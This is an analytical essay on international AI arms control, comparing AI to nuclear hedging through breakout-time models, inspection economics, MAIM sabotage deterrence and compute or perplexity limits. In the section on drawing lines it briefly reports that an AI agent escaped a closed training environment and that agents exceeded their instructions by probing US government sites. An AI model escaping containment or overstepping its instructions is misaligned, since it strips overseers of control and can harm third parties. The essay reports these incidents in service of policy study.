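The model Gan uses for a follower's progress can also estimate breakout time during a pause. If both countries agree to stop improving their AI and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and respond.

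The simpler equation in the last section put the follower's own research into a single term, R. In full, the follower's speed is

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, on a scale where 0 means that AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means that it surpasses human scientists in every field. The part before the plus sign represents the follower's own research, where a is a base speed, e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity as the country adds chips, and φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the help researchers get from their own AI. The part after it represents diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge, which stops if the follower catches up.

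In Gan's example, the leader is at 0, the follower starts 0.058 behind, and diffusion of the leader's knowledge closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. In the first month, the follower gains about 0.0062 from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own research. At that rate it would catch up in less than eight months, but it takes 12 because diffusion adds less as the gap narrows.

The longer both countries pause, the less time the follower would need to catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Neither country's capability changes while both comply with the pause, but after two years the follower's own research would begin at four times its original speed. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

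Gan's pause differs greatly from the Iran agreement, which capped the number of centrifuges. The pause stops the research but lets both countries keep adding chips, and those chips account for the entire decline in breakout time in Gan's figures. If both countries also stopped adding chips, e^(γt) would stop growing, and the breakout time would stay the same unless someone found better methods.

AI's ability to help build its successor has little effect on these results. Research is ten times as productive at the top of Gan's scale as at 0, but the follower has so little distance to cover that its own AI adds only about 14 percent to its research speed while it catches up. The effect would be much greater for the September proposal, which measures the time to a dangerous capability rather than to the rival's current level. Gan's 12 months and the proposal's two to three years are therefore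 estimates of different things, although both describe a breakout.

### What inspections cost

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. In the example, honoring the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the rival restarts its program and both countries are back in an open race. Cheating offers no advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5, the same as honoring the pause.

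As the follower's catch-up time falls, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 percent. At the start of the pause, they need to be able to discover a secret program in 31 months on average; after two years, they need to be able to do so in 15. More intensive inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from avoiding a race. With Gan's numbers, spending reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them.

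Deterrence in this sense does not make the countries safe. If one of them cheated anyway, it would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

The figure of 18.9 months is precise only because it was calculated from precise inputs. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The equation's parameters are no better supported, because Gan chose them to match the scenario's assumed lag and catch-up time. The table shows how much the date changes when one assumption is varied.

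| Assumption | When both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The rival needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | Until month 25.5 |
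| The follower has as much compute as the leader but gains nothing from diffusion | Never |
| A race between the two countries would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row uses the risk of catastrophe used in the rest of Gan's model instead of the milder risks in the main example. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart if it caught the follower cheating would not be credible. If the risk from a race were 28 percent, the threat would be credible from the beginning, but the countries would gain so little from the pause that they would abandon it almost at once.

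Gan also assumes that the leader loses something decisive when the follower overtakes it. But in the main example, the pause is scheduled to end after three years, and a leader that does nothing until then still reaches the top of the scale first. Overtaking would be decisive only if the follower could exploit a temporary lead.

The trend Gan finds is more useful than the date. If chips accumulate during a pause, each country has less and less time to respond to cheating, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same. Inspections that are fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the second. Plan A, the proposal Gan examines, would pause development for five years, so its negotiators would have to tighten inspections over time, limit chips, or end the pause early.

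### Three months behind, or seven

Researchers can measure how far one AI model trails another, but this lag is not necessarily a breakout time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

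When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It grew by 29 days over the next 29 days because no one released a better open-weight model. Lags measured this way rise steadily and then drop when a better model is released, so their length depends partly on when they are measured.

The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap widened again over the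 summer. On a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

A follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, while its breakout time is how long it would need to reach a level it has not yet reached, possibly by a different route from the leader's. Gan's example shows that lag is a poor guide to breakout time. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it relies mainly on the leader's knowledge, but 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research. Benchmark scores would show the same lag in both cases.

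Most measured lags also describe followers that can still learn from the leader as it advances, partly through distillation. Without that help, followers three months behind might need more than three months to reach the leader's current level. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

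The dates are also uncertain. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that tests a model for three months before releasing it appears three months less advanced than it is. This omission is serious for a breakout estimate, because a secret program would not appear in the data.

Even an exact measure of how far a model lags behind the frontier would not show how far it is from being dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity, but it could already do this task. A model at the frontier can also be years from a capability that nobody has achieved.

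Lags are more useful for planning defenses, which doesn't require predicting when a rival will catch up with a halted leader. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

Open-weight models also limit what a pause could achieve. Destroying the strongest closed models would set a rogue developer back only as far as the best open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. The September proposal estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind. Adding these gives 18 to 32 months. With Raschka's figure of about three months, the range is 15 to 27 months. Most of this second range falls short of the two-to-three-year target, so limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

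### Testing an estimate

American officials used centrifuges as well as calculation to estimate Iran's breakout time. The Arms Control Association cites a 2015 *New York Times* report that the United States had its own set of Iran's oldest centrifuge model, which it used to check its assumptions about how well the machines worked. Estimates for Iran's newer models were less certain because those models had a shorter public record.

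Researchers could try something similar for AI by giving a skilled team the strongest permitted model and a fixed number of chips, then timing how long it took to reproduce a capability that a leading company already had but had not explained. Repeating the exercise with more chips, or with a better model, would show which shortened the work more. This would be expensive, and a successful team would have created another copy of whatever the pause was supposed to prevent. It would also measure only the distance to capabilities that already exist. Analysts of Iran knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs because other countries had built bombs, but nobody has yet built the self-improving AI that the September proposal is meant to keep two or three years away.

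## Can rivals tell preparation from intent?

An estimate of breakout time shows how soon a rival could have a dangerous capability, but not whether it wants one. Outsiders usually have to infer the rival's aim from what it builds, and a hedging government has good reason to make that difficult. If AI developers can also obscure their aims, other countries will struggle to tell ordinary growth from a bid for dominance. The analogy to nuclear hedging is weaker if developers can't hide their aims or don't try to.

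### What makes a buildup deniable

A buildup is deniable when a government can work toward a weapon, or the option of one, and still offer an innocent explanation that outsiders can't disprove. The government needs a believable civilian or defensive purpose. Sweden's protection research had one, at least until FOA asked for cost estimates for a plutonium factory. Iran could offer few civilian reasons for enriching uranium to 60 percent. The innocent and military versions of the work must also look alike, as they do inside an enrichment plant. No single step can reveal the aim, and each must seem too small to justify a reaction.

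A government can hide a capability, an aim, or both. Japan accounts for its plutonium to within a few kilograms, so it hides very little capability, yet scholars still disagree about why it keeps the fuel cycle. Hiding the capability, as a state with a secret enrichment plant does, is riskier because if foreign intelligence finds the plant, the secrecy becomes evidence about the aim. Hedgers therefore do better with plants that are openly visible but whose purpose is hard to determine with confidence.

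### Detection and disclosure

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far its military and civilian development follow the same path, how countries deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

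Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect without close inspection. Such inspection is risky for the inspected state when integration is high, because inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others. The table shows how the two properties combine.

| Type of technology | Examples | Effect on arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Few obstacles |
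| Distinguishable, many uses | Warships, combat aircraft | Inspections would expose secrets, but states can often do without them |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | Production of fissile material | States need intrusive inspections and can usually accept them |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | Satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons | States need intrusive inspections but will not accept them |

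Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that inspections could reveal too much about American spacecraft.

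Missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because Moscow refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open pads, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. A technology's position in the scheme can therefore change as countries find new uses for it or deploy it differently.

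Vaynman and Volpe class fissile material production as a technology with few uses, which outsiders can't easily tell apart. The early stages of a plutonium program were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program", according to a 1963 American intelligence estimate. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry. This helps explain why so many governments let the IAEA in.

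The 24 technologies they classify do not include AI, because they count only weapons and delivery systems, not technologies that improve other weapons. They discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they predict that it will fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, with any difference lying in the software. Governments and companies will also use AI so widely that access to one system could expose many others. The prediction seems sound, although AI differs in kind from the cases that support the theory. By this reasoning, AI is about as deniable as nuclear technology but much harder to inspect.

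Vaynman and Volpe returned to the problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. According to the editors' summary, the chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would give military systems a feature that others could recognize, such as distinct hardware or a verifiable watermark. This would reduce confusion over military equipment, much as silos did for missiles. It would help less with a general-purpose model that a company trains for ordinary customers and a government later adopts, because the model would have been civilian when inspectors saw it.

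### What outsiders can see

Some AI activity is easy to observe. Epoch AI's analysts could estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, and large companies publish what they spend. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply of chips. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so observing it may not reveal its purpose. American officials had the same difficulty with nuclear plants. In 1967, one of them argued that the United States could often find a plant on its own but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection.

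Training methods are harder to see than chips and can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for considerably less than American companies were spending on their models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Anyone who judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, and a model's abilities are hard to measure even with full access to it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting".

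Intelligence services presumably know more than the public does. AI Frontiers calls security at leading American companies "shockingly lax" and considers Chinese companies harder to infiltrate, though their open-weight models reveal a good deal. Beijing may therefore know about a model that an American company has kept secret from customers and competitors, which would make the capability harder to deny to the government most likely to worry about it.

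A system's purpose is its least visible part, and an AI system may not have a settled one. An engineer working on a nuclear warhead knows what it is for. But a team that improves a model's programming ability may be thinking about paying customers, even though the same improvement could also speed up AI research or help an army. A foreign government could read every document in the company and still not know how the model might affect its country, because nobody at the company had decided how the model would be used.

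### Announced ambitions

Hedging governments often advertise what they can do, but they seldom announce that they intend to build a bomb. Leading AI companies frequently announce what they intend to build, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most capable humans in every cognitive field, or superintelligence, which would surpass them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects some of these statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was "confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026.

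American politicians speak in similar terms. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

Companies trying to build AGI have little reason to deny an ambition that is legal and profitable. No treaty forbids AGI, and a company that says it is close to building it may find investors and staff more easily. By contrast, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that announced a bomb program would break its commitments and invite sanctions or an attack.

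This seriously weakens the claim that the AI buildup is deniable, at least for the United States. A government that openly tries to win a race can't easily describe its data centers as a by-product of ordinary commerce. The leading American developers nearly reverse the hedger's position. Japan is open about its plutonium and denies wanting a bomb, whereas these companies declare their goal and keep their methods and some of their models secret.

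Still, a company's announcement that it wants AGI doesn't show whether it hopes to cure diseases, dominate a market or arm its government. Public statements can also be exaggerated. Despite the rhetoric, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that the United States and China were in a race to AGI, in the sense that the main purpose of each country's AI policy was to reach it first. A Chinese official who took every American speech literally might see a coordinated national project where there were mostly competing companies.

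Chinese developers fit the pattern of hedging better. According to AI Frontiers, they usually tie their goals to the national strategy for global AI leadership by 2030. Leadership could mean better factories and phones as easily as superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They may well be right, but a government keeping its options open could make the same public statements, so the statements can't settle the question.

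### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without waiting for a treaty. They expect that if only one country had superintelligence, it would gain overwhelming military power, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded. If every country expected such disruption, none would openly bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

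The proposal resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following this proposal would act first, to stop a rival from gaining a capability. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) itself compares the proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This is a policy of preventive attack, the kind that makes latency dangerous in Fuhrmann's theory, though Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will usually be enough.

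They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI anyway, so it is safer to manage that threat together. Governments would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, respond in graduated steps that leave time to back down, and let each other verify what their data centers are doing. They would also avoid protecting the centers so heavily that rivals could no longer interfere with them.

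Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China must then disrupt American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them:

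0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

He therefore thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI substantially. The figures are personal judgments. Delaney notes that the steps also influence one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate.

### When is the line near?

Deterrence requires a country to know which actions will provoke its rival, and requires the rival to notice those actions. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear event to respond to. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest an equivalent for AI, an "intelligence recursion", which begins when AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and could quickly lead to superintelligence.

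*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier development, finds several faults with drawing the line at automated AI research. The line comes very late, because automated research may be only a short step from a decisive advantage. A developer can also approach it gradually, by letting AI do slightly more of the research with each new model, so that no single model justifies an attack. A model trained to write better software for customers will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service has to make the same prediction with less information.

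An observer can mistake preparation for intent or fail to notice a real attempt. AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits, gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States misreads this as a rush to build superintelligence and attacks. In the second, American spies miss an important new method and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

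False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose intelligence services assess a rival's AI projects 1,000 times, and the rival is close to a dangerous capability in 50 of them. If the services correctly flag 90 percent of those cases and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest, they will produce 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the warnings will be right. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare and look like ordinary ones.

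A frightened government might act on such a warning anyway. If a strike would work, it is worth carrying out when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the rival is near the line, L is the loss from letting it succeed, and C is the cost of attacking. A government that thinks L is ten times C will attack once p exceeds 10 percent, so a warning with a one-in-three chance of being right is more than enough. By describing superintelligence as a threat to national survival, the proposal's supporters make L very large, which lowers the standard of evidence.

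Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. This is partly right, since governments could panic even if MAIM had never been proposed. But a doctrine that encourages governments to prepare sabotage and expect it from others also makes it easier for them to act on a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce the danger through talks and verification, so their answer is strongest if governments adopt those measures before they threaten sabotage.

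They also argue that a line need not be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that line. Delaney similarly argues that NATO deters Russian aircraft from entering its airspace without announcing when it would shoot one down. In both examples, though, the defender can see what happened, because a blackout is obvious and a jet appears on radar. A country may be unable to tell whether a rival's AI has begun doing its own research, and being vague about the response doesn't help with that.

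Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They add that small early responses can show where the line is. Both points depend on someone detecting the recursion soon after it starts. Transparency would help, but MIRI considers the argument for it circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

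### Striking on ambiguous evidence

Governments have attacked nuclear programs without knowing whether the target state had decided to build a bomb, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. Deniability protects a hedging state only while its enemies consider the risk of waiting acceptable.

Rivals can also be wrong about the capability. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors later found no active nuclear program. A successful strike may not end the uncertainty either. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, yet ten years later there were fears of an Iraqi bomb.

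Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which limited the harm an attacker could suffer. The United States and China could destroy each other's cities, so either would want far more evidence before attacking openly. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In the Cuban crisis, however, President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles as evidence.

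Attacks smaller than a missile strike are more plausible. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection notes that a state is hard to deter if it expects its attack to stay secret, though an attack small enough to hide may achieve less. On this view, Kreps and colleagues' volume gives more reason to fear that a state will interfere covertly on weak evidence than that it will launch a sudden missile strike. A victim that blamed the wrong country, or mistook an accident for an attack, could still start a larger conflict.

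Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects difficult to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give rivals less reason to try one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts directly with the sabotage proposal, which relies on data centers staying vulnerable. Protection may discourage an attack, but a rival that can't tell preparation from intent may take it as a sign that the owner is about to bid for dominance.

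### Clearer evidence at a price

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Outsiders can observe these activities far more easily than a change in how a company does research. But these activities also have the most believable civilian explanations, so states would have to forbid or restrict much harmless activity to be sure of stopping the dangerous kind. MIRI accepts that these limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

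Inspections could let more of that activity continue. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the Non-Proliferation Treaty to spy on their nuclear industry. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow they were not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. A hedging state that cares more about reassuring its rivals than about secrecy can gain by opening its plants to inspectors.

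For AI, Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Neither would have to stop training, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Gan models monitoring mainly as an expense, whereas Daley worries more about the secrets it could reveal. Records of chip use could show how a company runs its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Better analysis, including by AI, would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records. A government that feared this would share less, its rival would become more suspicious and demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow.

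Daley's remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, and to let that country check what leaves its data centers. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Even if it did, the two countries would still have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check that earthquakes were not secret nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

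## Does AI have a final step that a state could withhold?

A nuclear hedger prepares to build a weapon but holds back the last step, as Sweden did for years. The governments that signed the 1963 test ban agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, even though they disagreed about inspections. AI developers have no comparable event to watch for or avoid, which is a serious problem for the comparison with hedging. If AI has no last step to hold back, a country with large data centers and capable models is already using everything it has, so it isn't keeping an option open.

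### Capability that goes straight to work

AI developers usually put improvements to their models to use within months, and customers pay for them. An improved model can also be dangerous without anyone building a separate weapon. The open-weight model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks was an ordinary product that anyone could download.

There is no agreed test for when a dangerous capability has arrived either. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe the evidence. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, intelligence services are unlikely to have comparable evidence of superintelligence, and people may recognize it only gradually.

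Companies do most AI development, and they lose ground to competitors when they stop. Nearly all states have also promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop short of a bomb, which gives them a standing reason to do so, while AI developers have no such treaty.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Nuclear plants are also in use, and the one at Almelo has sold fuel for decades. A nuclear test is an imperfect marker, since neither Israel nor South Africa has a confirmed test. A country can evidently stop short of a weapon without a treaty and with private industry heavily involved. Sweden adopted its policy of freedom of action ten years before the treaty, and private firms part-owned the company that built its reactors.

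But the Swedish firms had no market for a bomb and could sell electricity without building one. An AI company that stops short of the best model it could build gives up the most valuable product it could sell. Someone also has to enrich reactor fuel further and build a weapon before it can destroy a city, whereas the model a company sells to hospitals may also be able to find weaknesses in a power grid.

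A better reply is that developers do hold some things back. In November 2026, OpenAI published a score for an internal model it had not released, and it had halted training twice in the preceding months. It is much less clear what developers would have to hold back for the comparison with an unfinished bomb to work.

### Four places to draw a line

| Possible line | Can outsiders observe it? | Can an actor stop just before it? | Is being near it already harmful? |
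|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Barely, even with access to the company | Only at an arbitrary point | Probably, because development speeds up |
| Superintelligence | No agreed sign exists | Only if developers can predict it | Very likely |
| Release of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model escapes or someone steals it |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Rarely | Yes | Somewhat |

To enforce a threshold set at automated research, an inspector would have to measure how much of the research AI already does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing this share, along with figures on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard an outside check can be. METR, which evaluates AI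 models, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged the speedup to be about twofold on well-specified tasks.

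These evaluators had the company's cooperation, which a foreign intelligence service would not have. A developer could promise to stop when AI did half of its research, but half is no more natural a stopping point than three-fifths. If the estimate is roughly right, the acceleration that would justify such a limit has also begun.

To stop just before superintelligence, a developer would have to recognize that it was close, and test scores are a poor guide to that. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares one widely used index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. So the tests are becoming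 less useful as the decision to stop becomes more important. Even if a developer did stop just before its system surpassed people at everything, the system would presumably already surpass them at hacking.

Release is much easier to observe, and a company can delay it indefinitely. But unlike plutonium in a guarded store, a model can act on its own and do harm before its release. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped the closed environment used for training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer, and an earlier halt in July after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

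Military use of AI is too broad to count as a single final step, since armies already use AI for many routine tasks. Giving an AI system control over a nuclear launch is a narrower step, and the closest analogue to assembling a bomb. The United States and China could presumably both do this, but according to the Modern War Institute, both have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

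But outsiders could hardly verify the promise. Stanford's Herbert Lin observes that governments rarely define terms such as "keeping a human in the loop", and that the phrase may not cover AI that assesses warnings of an attack. A system that only advises could still rush a commander into a mistake. Even a state that kept the promise could still build superintelligence for any other purpose.

### A limit on training compute

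Because capability is so hard to mark off, researchers at MIRI propose limiting something inspectors can count, the number of operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, published in November, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that has served as a legal threshold. The coalition would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

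The chip limit complements the training limits. Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating. But Colossus 2, with the computing power of more than a million H100s, could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in half an hour. A real training run would take longer to prepare and carry out, but not because of a shortage of chips.

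Inspectors would therefore have to know more or less continuously what the chips in large data centers were doing. The IAEA can visit a store of sealed plutonium at intervals because moving and processing the material takes time, but a data center can switch from permitted to forbidden work without moving anything. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips that distinguish running a model from training one.

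An agreement like this would create the missing final step. Each member with large data centers would have an obvious capability that it had promised not to use, and the others would worry about how fast it could break the promise. Latent states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are in the same position. On this view, no state is hedging with AI now because there is no agreed limit to stop at.

Better methods could still make the line obsolete. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws based on the scale of initial training might miss gains from models that spend more computation reasoning about each answer. To limit such advances, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview many of them and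 protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research.

The ban on AI research is the least convincing part of the draft. Nobody measures research in computing operations, and when Sweden tried to permit protection research while forbidding weapon design, its defense institute did some of both under the label of protection research. A ban on AI research would face the same difficulty in thousands of private offices, where much of the work would also be useful for permitted products. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI would weaken their scheme and that governments lack the political will to adopt it. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

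### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit what a model learns in training, however much compute the developer uses. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the measure in *People must remain in control of the future*.

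A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. To score it, researchers give it N tokens of text that it has not seen and calculate its loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, and log-perplexity is L. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1, while a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

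*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from its own codebase. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

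How soon models reach that range depends heavily on which trend continues. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If negotiators set a limit based on the old trend, models could reach it before the negotiators had agreed on how to enforce it.

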